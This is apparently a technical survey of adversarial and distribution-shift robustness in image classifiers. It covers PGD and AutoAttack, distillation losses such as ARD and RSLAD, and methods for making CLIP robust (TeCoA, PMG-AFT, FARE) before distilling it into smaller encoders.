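# Distilling robustness from large pretrained and vision-language models into smaller ones

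## Background: distillation, adversarial examples and distribution shift

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Engineers use it when the most accurate model available is too large or slow for the phone or vehicle that has to run it. Ordinary distillation is meant to preserve the teacher's accuracy. Since about 2019, researchers have also tried to preserve its robustness, meaning how much of that accuracy remains when the test images differ from the training images. Much recent work on image classifiers starts from large models pretrained on captioned images, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, because these models handle unfamiliar images better than small classifiers do.

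"Robustness" covers two properties. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images deliberately altered to cause errors, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. Out-of-distribution robustness is accuracy on unaltered images that differ in source or style from the training images, such as sketches in place of photographs. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the same distinction, but limits the second kind to cases where the object stays the same while its context or rendering changes. The two are tested separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

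### Attacks and perturbation radii

An adversarial example is an image $x$ plus a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes a model $f$ misclassify it. The attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the model's loss $L$ on the true label $y$ as far as possible:

$$\max_{\Vert\delta\Vert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The bound $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which most of this literature uses, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so papers write the radius as a fraction of 255. A radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

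Projected gradient descent, or PGD, solves this problem approximately. It starts from a random point inside the allowed box around the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) used ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255 for training, and twenty steps for testing, on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. In that paper, a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters) trained in the ordinary way classified 94.75% of the clean test images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

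PGD depends on informative gradients, and some defences have looked strong only because they made the gradients uninformative. One was "defensive distillation", which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. It trains a network on the softened outputs of another network of the same design. Carlini and Wagner broke it soon afterwards with better attacks. AutoAttack is now the usual safeguard against such errors. It combines four attacks: a PGD variant that sets its own step size; a second variant that maximises a different loss; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction; and Square, which uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

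Accuracy is usually a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports 51.11% under one version of 20-step PGD and 45.83% under AutoAttack, so results based on PGD alone probably overestimate robustness somewhat.

Studies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 nearly always use a radius of 8/255. On larger images, such as those in ImageNet, the common radii are 2/255 and 4/255. Robust accuracies measured at different radii or under different attacks are not comparable, which makes it hard to rank results from separate papers.

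### Shifted test sets and effective robustness

ImageNet is the standard benchmark for image classification, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million labelled training images. Researchers have built several further test sets that keep its classes, or some of them, and change the pictures:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure to obtain new photographs.
- ImageNet-A consists of images from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that a ResNet-50 got wrong. It covers 200 classes. The "A" stands for "adversarial", though nobody has perturbed a pixel.
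- ImageNet-R holds renditions of the objects, such as paintings, cartoons and toys.
- ImageNet-Sketch holds drawings.
- ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, simulated weather and compression artefacts to existing test images.

ImageNet-C is a synthetic shift because it modifies existing pictures, and the other four are natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) emphasize this distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* because they found that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicts robustness to natural ones.

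They also showed that raw accuracy on a shifted set is a poor measure of robustness, because a more accurate classifier does better almost everywhere. In their illustration, one model scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, and a second model scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses five. To separate the two effects they fitted a line through 78 ImageNet models that had no special robustness training, after putting the accuracies on a logit scale. The line gives the shifted accuracy $\beta(a)$ that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $a$. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

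$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

A model on the line has $\rho = 0$. A training method could raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when the method is applied to a given model. They ask for gains in both measures.

Across the 204 models tested, the line fitted ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and most robustness methods left models on it. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, but their gains were small: 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, and 1.5 points for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was slightly below the line.

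ImageNet-A consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so any model with lower ImageNet accuracy than a ResNet-50 scores close to chance on it. Many students are about the size of a ResNet-50, and a low score for them is partly due to how the images were selected.

### CLIP as a zero-shot classifier

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that map images and text to vectors in a shared space. CLIP was trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs in batches of 32,768. For each batch, the model computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. The training loss is the average of two cross-entropy losses, one for matching each image to its own caption and one for matching each caption to its own image.

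Nothing in this procedure fixes a list of categories, so a user can supply one afterwards. To classify an image $x$ into $K$ classes, one writes a short text $y_c$ for each class, typically "A photo of a dog." and so on, and encodes all of them. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the resulting probabilities as

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp\big(100\,\cos(E_{\text{im}}(x),\,E_{\text{lang}}(y_c))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(100\,\cos(E_{\text{im}}(x),\,E_{\text{lang}}(y_j))\big)}$$

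where $E_{\text{im}}$ and $E_{\text{lang}}$ are the two encoders. This is zero-shot classification, because the model has had no training on the categories as such. The factor of 100 comes from a learned temperature, which the designers capped at that value to keep training stable, and it has a large effect. If an image has similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 with three class texts, the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. An attacker who can shift those similarities by two or three hundredths can change the answer.

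The text vectors do not depend on the image, so one can compute them once and store them. They then act as the weights of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, which is how *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the whole system. This is convenient for distillation because a smaller image encoder that maps images into the same space can use the teacher's text vectors unchanged, and can handle new classes when new texts are added.

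The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its labelled examples, about the same accuracy as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all of them. Using the template above instead of bare class names added 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different templates added a further 3.5. Under natural shifts, the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than earlier ImageNet models, and reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

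That advantage was easy to lose. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, and rose clearly only on ImageNet-V2, the shifted set most like ImageNet. Radford and colleagues had no confident explanation. Distillation could cause a similar loss, since a student that learns from ImageNet pictures also adapts to ImageNet.

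CLIP is less robust to artificial changes in an image than to natural shifts. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model keeps on shifted data. A large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) kept about 94% of its accuracy on natural shifts but only 68% on artificial ones such as blur, noise and stylised textures. A ResNet-50 labelled RN50-Adv-Smooth, whose name suggests it was adversarially trained, showed the reverse pattern, keeping 39% on natural shifts and 65% on artificial ones. The study did not test adversarial attacks, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. CLIP gains real resistance to attack after adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on perturbed images and is described in the next section.

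Robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to distribution shift do not bring each other. Adversarial training teaches a model to give a stable answer inside a tiny box around each training photograph, and no drawing of a dog lies within 8/255 of a photograph of one. Pretraining on varied pictures never includes the worst-case pixel changes that an attacker would choose. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Zi and colleagues found that it took a ResNet-18 from 94.65% to 83.38% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Since ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift, a loss of that size tends to reduce accuracy under shift too. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) describes a second mechanism, in which adversarial training changes how heavily a model relies on spurious features. These are cues, such as a typical background, that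 go with a class in the training data but may not elsewhere.

Taori and colleagues found exceptions on two test sets that check whether predictions stay the same across neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models had substantial effective robustness on these sets, 6.7 and 4.9 points on average, but their relative robustness was still negative on both because they were less accurate to begin with. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of adversarial defences, also found that models with high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to have high robust accuracy on corrupted or newly sampled versions of it, so resistance to attack seems to carry over to similar datasets.

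### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the form of distillation that most later work uses. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

The temperature $t$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly across classes. The student trains at the same temperature, with the teacher's probabilities as "soft targets". These are useful largely because they include probabilities for the wrong answers. A picture of a BMW, for example, is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A label that gives only the correct class leaves this information out.

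The loss compares the two sets of probabilities by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they agree and grows as they part. With $T$ for the teacher, $S$ for the student and CE for cross-entropy with the true label, the usual objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),y\big) + \alpha\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\Vert\,S^t(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

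The superscript marks outputs at temperature $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between teacher and label. The factor $t^2$ is there because the gradients of the soft term shrink as $1/t^2$, and without it a change of temperature would also change the balance. (Some papers write the student first inside the KL; this report puts the teacher first throughout.)

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It made 146 test errors when trained by itself and 74 when it also had to match the soft targets of a larger teacher network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities on other digits had conveyed most of what a 3 looks like. Results like this give people hope that distillation can also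 pass on robustness on images the student never trains on.

A student can also match a teacher's internal features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi et al., 2025) points out that, unlike matching output probabilities, this does not tie the student to a fixed list of classes. With CLIP, the natural feature to match is the image vector.

### Adversarial training with a teacher

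Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\Vert\delta\Vert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

At each training step, PGD finds a perturbation that raises the loss under the current weights $\theta$, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. This adversarial training gives small networks much less robustness than large ones, which is the practical reason for using a teacher. Adversarial distillation keeps the min-max structure and replaces some or all of the true labels with the teacher's probabilities.

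A small example shows what this changes. Suppose the true class of a perturbed image is "cat", and the teacher gives it probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The student gives 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, so the attack has succeeded. With the true label as target the loss is $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$. With the teacher as target it is

$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.40} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.50} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.18$$

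At temperature 1, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the target's. Here the label gives gradients of −0.60, +0.50 and +0.10 on the three logits, and the teacher's target gives exactly half of each. The teacher's gradient reaches zero when the student matches its probabilities, including 0.70 for cat, whereas the label's gradient keeps pushing the student's probability for cat toward 1, even though the teacher's own prediction is uncertain.

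If the student's probabilities for the two wrong answers are swapped, to 0.10 for dog and 0.50 for truck, the label loss is still 0.92 because it depends only on the probability of cat. The KL rises to about 0.51, and gradient descent on the KL now raises the dog logit, which the label loss would have lowered. So the soft target adds a limit on how confident the student should become and a ranking of the wrong answers.

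Goldblum and colleagues introduced an early version of this, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), which remains the usual baseline. The attack maximises the student's cross-entropy on the true label. The student then learns to match its output on the perturbed image $x'$ to the teacher's output on the clean image $x$. They also tried using the teacher's output on the perturbed image, as in the example above, but this lowered both clean and robust accuracy. It also takes more compute, because the teacher must process every new perturbed image, whereas its clean outputs can be stored in advance. Which output makes the better target is still an open question, and *DARD* (2025) blends the teacher's probabilities on clean and perturbed images into one target.

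The ARD paper reports that robustness sometimes transfers from teacher to student even when the student isn't trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a MobileNetV2 student reached 38.21% robust accuracy through ordinary distillation on clean images from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, whose own robust accuracy was 44.46%. But the effect is fragile. Putting 5% of the loss weight on the true labels cut the student's robust accuracy to 9.65%, and on CIFAR-100 a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

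ARD worked in the cases where clean distillation failed. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 27.64% accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 22.80% for the same network adversarially trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet teacher of 46 million parameters and a student of 2.3 million, the corresponding figures were 50.42% and 46.90%. ARD took about 41 hours on one GPU, as long as adversarial training alone, while clean distillation took five.

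Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), by Zi and colleagues, does not use the true labels. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean image, both on that image and on its perturbed version. The attack also uses these probabilities, searching for the perturbation that moves the student's output furthest from them. The temperature stays at 1. The table compares RSLAD with ARD, plain adversarial training and TRADES, a 2019 method that uses the network's own clean prediction as a soft target. The last column gives the AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 that Zi and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their teacher, a WideResNet, scored 53.08%.

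| Method | Loss that training minimises | Loss that the attack maximises | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),y)$ | 45.83% |
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x)\Vert S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x)\Vert S(x'))$ | 49.23% |
| ARD | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S^t(x),y)+\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}(T^t(x)\Vert S^t(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),y)$ | 49.19% |
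| RSLAD | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\Vert S(x))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\Vert S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\Vert S(x'))$ | 51.49% |

Part of RSLAD's lead over ARD comes from longer training, because RSLAD was trained for 300 passes over the data and ARD for 200. With 300 passes, ARD reached 49.70%, which leaves RSLAD a modest gain of just under two points. Replacing only ARD's attack loss with RSLAD's gave 50.35%, and replacing only its training loss gave 49.94%, so both changes contribute. TRADES, which has no separate teacher, matches ARD in this comparison.

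The choice of teacher had a larger effect. When Zi and colleagues reran RSLAD with soft labels from a teacher trained only on clean images, the student's AutoAttack accuracy fell to 42.87%, below plain adversarial training. Labels that merely spread a little probability evenly over the wrong classes gave 47.88%. Goldblum and colleagues found the same pattern with ARD, where students of non-robust teachers reached 42.51% and 44.61% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.90% without a teacher. Even a more robust teacher can fail to help the student or can harm it, which Lee and Chung (2026) try to explain in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. At least in these CIFAR experiments, a non-robust teacher was worse than none, and a CLIP model straight from pretraining would also be non-robust.

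## How a large CLIP model is made robust enough to teach

An ordinary CLIP model has almost no adversarial robustness to pass on. In *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, Dong, Liu and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on 15 datasets. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. B means the base size (L is large), and 32 is the width of a patch in pixels. The model's average accuracy was 64.90% on clean images and 3.85% after 20 steps of PGD at 2/255. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced accuracy from 59.13% to 0.54%.

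Larger CLIP models also lose their accuracy under attack. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked ViT-L/14 at the same radius with the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%. A strong attack can remove nearly all accuracy even at the smaller radius of 1/255, where Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, measured 17.38% for ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD and 1.74% under AutoAttack.

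Researchers usually make a large CLIP model robust by briefly fine-tuning its image encoder on adversarial images while keeping the text encoder frozen. The three main methods differ in the output they train the image encoder to produce for a perturbed image.

### TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. The frozen text encoder first turns the class names of the fine-tuning dataset into text vectors. The image encoder $E$ then goes through standard adversarial training, with these vectors in place of a learned final layer. With $p_y(x)$ for the zero-shot probability of the true class, the objective is

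$$\min_{E}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\Vert\delta\Vert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)$$

The text vectors are used to keep images and captions aligned. Adversarial training without them breaks this alignment, and *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes the loss of zero-shot ability to that.

Mao and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 for ten passes over the data, using a weak two-step PGD at 1/255, and reported an average gain of more than 31 points over plain CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this evaluation used a weaker version of one of the AutoAttack losses, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added inputs and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. With text guidance, full fine-tuning worked better. Wang and colleagues later found the same. In their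 tests, clean accuracy was 28.50% with prompt tuning and 46.99% with full fine-tuning.

TeCoA lowers clean accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues applied TeCoA to a ViT-L/14 at 2/255, with ten PGD steps and two passes over ImageNet. Clean ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, as expected from training on ImageNet labels. Average clean accuracy on the 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify the exact model of a car, it fell from 77.9% to 50.1%.

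They trace this to two properties of the loss. First, it uses only the text vectors of ImageNet's classes, so the encoder can distort the parts of the space where other classes lie. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the image vector. That length can therefore change during fine-tuning, which harms systems such as LLaVA, a chatbot that reads images through a CLIP encoder and uses the vectors without normalizing their length.

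### PMG-AFT

Wang and colleagues added the original CLIP as a teacher. Their method, Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning or PMG-AFT, creates the perturbed image $x'$ exactly as TeCoA does, but then minimises three terms:

$$-\ln p_y(x') \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{0}(x')\,\Vert\,p(x')\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prediction of the model in training, $p^0$ is that of the frozen original, and both weights are 1. (The paper prints the two KL terms in the reverse order.) The first term is TeCoA's. The second keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's, and the third trains the new model to give the same answer with and without the perturbation. The original CLIP also processes the perturbed image. It has no robustness, but the attack targets the new model, so the original probably still classifies many of these images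 correctly.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, and tested it on 16 datasets with perturbations of up to 1/255. Plain CLIP had 59.98% clean accuracy. TeCoA reached 46.99% clean accuracy and 10.33% under AutoAttack, while PMG-AFT reached 55.71% and 17.91%. An epoch took 849 seconds with PMG-AFT and 551 with TeCoA.

They also added the terms one at a time. The teacher term alone raised clean accuracy by 11.29 points over TeCoA, but raised accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 1.48. Adding the third term raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. So the original CLIP mostly helped preserve the model's existing knowledge, and most of the extra robustness came from the third term, which doesn't use a teacher.

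These gains shrink when the fine-tuning set is ImageNet. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, PMG-AFT was about one point better than TeCoA on both clean and robust accuracy. *AGFT* (2026) suggests this is partly because PMG-AFT's default settings come from the smaller dataset and may not suit ImageNet.

### FARE as distillation

Schlarmann and colleagues dropped the labels and the text encoder altogether. Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE) asks for one thing, that the vector of a perturbed image stay where the original encoder $E_0$ put the clean image:

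$$\min_{E}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\Vert\delta\Vert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\Vert E(x_i+\delta)-E_0(x_i)\big\Vert_2^2$$

The maximum includes the case of no perturbation, so a small loss also means that the new encoder's output is close to the old one's on clean images.

FARE is in effect adversarial distillation. The teacher is the original CLIP encoder, and the student is a copy of the same size that starts from the teacher's weights. As in ARD, the student sees the perturbed image and the teacher sees the clean one. As in RSLAD, the attack maximises the same distance that training minimises. Unusually, the student ends up far more robust than its teacher, because all of its robustness comes from the perturbations generated during training. The teacher only supplies the target output for each image.

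Matching the vectors also protects the zero-shot classifier, including for classes that nobody named during training. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that, for any text vector $t$,

$$\big|\cos(E(x),t)-\cos(E_0(x),t)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\Vert E_0(x)\Vert_2}\,\big\Vert E(x)-E_0(x)\big\Vert_2$$

and the same bound holds with the length of $E(x)$ in the denominator. If the original vector has length 10 and the new one lies 0.1 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.02. The argument works for any pair of vectors, so it also covers $E(x+\delta)$. A change of 0.02 can still reverse a close decision, which is why FARE models are far from immune.

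Training took two passes over ImageNet without labels, with ten PGD steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

### What each method keeps and loses

Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 with TeCoA and with FARE, each once at a radius of 2/255 and once at 4/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the training radius in brackets. The attacked columns use the first two AutoAttack attacks with 100 steps each, and "other" is the average over 13 datasets not used in training.

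| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Other, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Other, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 43.1 | 16.6 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

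TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, both with and without an attack. This agrees with the CIFAR result that a non-robust teacher does worse than labels on the dataset used for training. On the other datasets, FARE has about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training radius, and it gives up little or no robustness unless the attack exceeds the training radius. FARE trained at 4/255 beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 in all three "other" columns.

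FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. FARE scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which suggests that it gives nearly every image the same answer, so the lead is not real evidence of greater robustness. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%. FARE's 3.6-point lead over TeCoA at 2/255 remains when PCAM is excluded.

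Both methods greatly reduced clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures. It fell from 62.6% to between 18% and 26% in all four models, and FARE was slightly worse than TeCoA at both radii. Accuracy changed less on the two out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet in the test. FARE trained at 2/255 scored 85.5% on ImageNet-R and 59.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 87.9% and 59.6% for plain CLIP, while TeCoA fell to 80.1% and 58.4%. A FARE teacher could therefore, in principle, pass on both adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness.

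The effect on vector length is visible in LLaVA's caption scores. With its original encoder, LLaVA scored 115.5 for captioning ordinary photographs on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Swapping in the encoders trained at 2/255, without retraining LLaVA, lowered the score to 109.9 for FARE and 98.4 for TeCoA. Attacks at 2/255 designed to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence always succeeded against the original encoder and never against any of the fine-tuned ones.

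Dong and colleagues compared all three methods on ViT-B/32, with ImageNet as the fine-tuning set and a test radius of 2/255. Averaged over 15 datasets, clean accuracy was 48.83% for TeCoA, 49.71% for PMG-AFT and 56.68% for FARE. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.75%, 26.98% and 29.30%, respectively. FARE was again best overall, but it still lost eight points of clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tried matching internal features instead of output probabilities in PMG-AFT and got worse results on both measures. With squared distance between features, clean accuracy fell to 38.32%. They matched the original model's features on the perturbed image, while FARE matches those on the clean image, and they also kept the label loss, which FARE does not use. Either difference could explain why their result differs from FARE's, but they did not test the two separately.

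### How much the size of the encoder matters

The case for distilling robustness into a small CLIP model is that large ones are more robust after the same treatment. The clearest comparison comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, who applied FARE at 4/255 with the same settings to ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. Across 13 datasets other than ImageNet, ViT-B/32 averaged 48.6% accuracy on clean images, 33.7% under attack at 2/255 and 21.9% at 4/255, while ViT-L/14 averaged 61.1%, 45.9% and 32.4%. The gap at 2/255 was wider on ImageNet, where ViT-B/32 reached 29.6% and ViT-L/14 reached 52.4%.

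Besides being larger, ViT-L/14 cuts the image into much smaller patches than the other model does, and it was about nine points more accurate before fine-tuning. That higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its lead under attack, because it kept 75% of its clean accuracy at 2/255, while the smaller model kept 69%.

Dong and colleagues report a much larger gap for TeCoA. Under 20-step PGD at 2/255, their ViT-B/32 averages 27.33% and their ViT-L/14 averages 54.19%. The second number needs caution because their ViT-L/14 differs a lot from the TeCoA model of the same size in the table above. It scores 73.45% on clean CIFAR-100 images, while the model Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 2/255 scores 60.7% and plain CLIP scores 71.1%. A weaker attack can't explain a difference on clean images, so the training or the testing must have differed. An advantage of about 12 points at 2/255 seems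 a safer estimate for unseen datasets.

A bigger network is not always more robust. Dong and colleagues found that, in CLIP models built on ResNets, moving from 50 to 101 layers raised TeCoA's accuracy under PGD from 23.20% to 26.61% but lowered FARE's from 24.27% to 22.32%.

The gains also seem to level off above ViT-L. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, extended FARE at 2/255 to two larger models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. Under the same two AutoAttack attacks at 2/255, ImageNet accuracy was 47.6% for ViT-L/14, 48.4% for ViT-H/14 and 41.8% for the even larger ViT-g/14. They suggest that a smaller training batch hurt ViT-g/14. They had too little computing power to train the biggest image encoders, so it is unclear from this work whether robustness would keep growing with size under better training.

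### Newer data and robust text encoders

Some work from 2026 changes the fine-tuning data instead of the model's size. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that methods trained on ImageNet partly memorise it. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 39.42% on ImageNet, but averaged 19.66% on four variants with similar classes and different pictures, and scored only 3.01% on ImageNet-A. The paper's own method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes on image-caption pairs from the web, as CLIP's pretraining did. It scored 31.15% on ImageNet and averaged 20.64% on the variants, a small gain of about one point for a loss of about eight on ImageNet. Plain CLIP averages 2.91% on the same variants, so almost all the improvement comes from adversarial fine-tuning itself.

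AdvFLYP still uses the original CLIP as a teacher. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), it combines FARE's feature matching with PMG-AFT's prediction matching. That paper proposes a further variant in which the limit on how far an image vector may drift depends on the image and on how the text encoder responds near it.

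Abad Rocamora and colleagues made the text encoder robust as well. A misspelt caption can shift its vector just as a perturbed image can, and they adapted FARE to this by asking the new text encoder $F$ to map an altered sentence $s'$ to where the original $F_0$ puts the correct sentence $s$:

$$\min_{F}\ \sum_i\ \max_{s'\,\text{near}\,s_i}\ \big\Vert F(s')-F_0(s_i)\big\Vert_2^2$$

"Near" means within a set number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters, which is one during training. Edits that create a new English word are not allowed, since they could change the sentence's meaning. Gradients do not identify the best character to change, so the attack tests random edits. It first tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position with the highest loss, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one with the highest loss. This took 3.23 seconds for a batch of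 128 sentences, compared with 15.17 seconds for the fastest version of an earlier attack, and models trained with it were nearly as robust.

AG-News is a set of news items that CLIP's text encoder can sort by topic. With one character changed, a ViT-L/14 with FARE's robust image encoder and the ordinary text encoder classified 44.5% of them correctly. Making the text encoder robust too raised this to 63.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy under image attack at 2/255 from 47.6% to 46.0%. Leaving out the rule about new words lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%.

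For an image classifier distilled from CLIP, this matters only if an attacker can edit the class descriptions, which they can't do when the text vectors are stored in advance. Systems that accept typed queries are exposed, and their protection is incomplete because Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tuned the two encoders separately and did not test an attacker who alters the image and the text together.

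## Distilling a robust CLIP into a smaller CLIP

Two 2025 studies try to transfer part of a large CLIP encoder's robustness advantage to a smaller model through distillation. In MOO-AD (adversarial distillation based on multi-objective optimization), Dong and colleagues first make a ViT-L/14 teacher robust with TeCoA, then distill it into CLIP models with a ViT-B/32, ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 image encoder. *MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses two large teachers at once, one robust and one ordinary.

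MOO-AD trains only the student's image encoder, for ten passes over ImageNet, on images perturbed with ten steps at 2/255. The tests use ImageNet's validation images and 14 other datasets. The student trains on none of the 14, but Dong and colleagues chose the method's settings on a tenth of CIFAR-10, one of those datasets.

### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

PGD, as described so far, produces untargeted adversaries. Each step raises the loss on the true class $c$, and the image can end up in any wrong class:

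$$x'_{i+1} = \Pi\Big[x'_i + s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'_i),\,c\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the clipping step. A targeted adversary heads for one chosen wrong class $c_t$ by lowering the loss on that class:

$$x'_{i+1} = \Pi\Big[x'_i - s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'_i),\,c_t\big)\Big]$$
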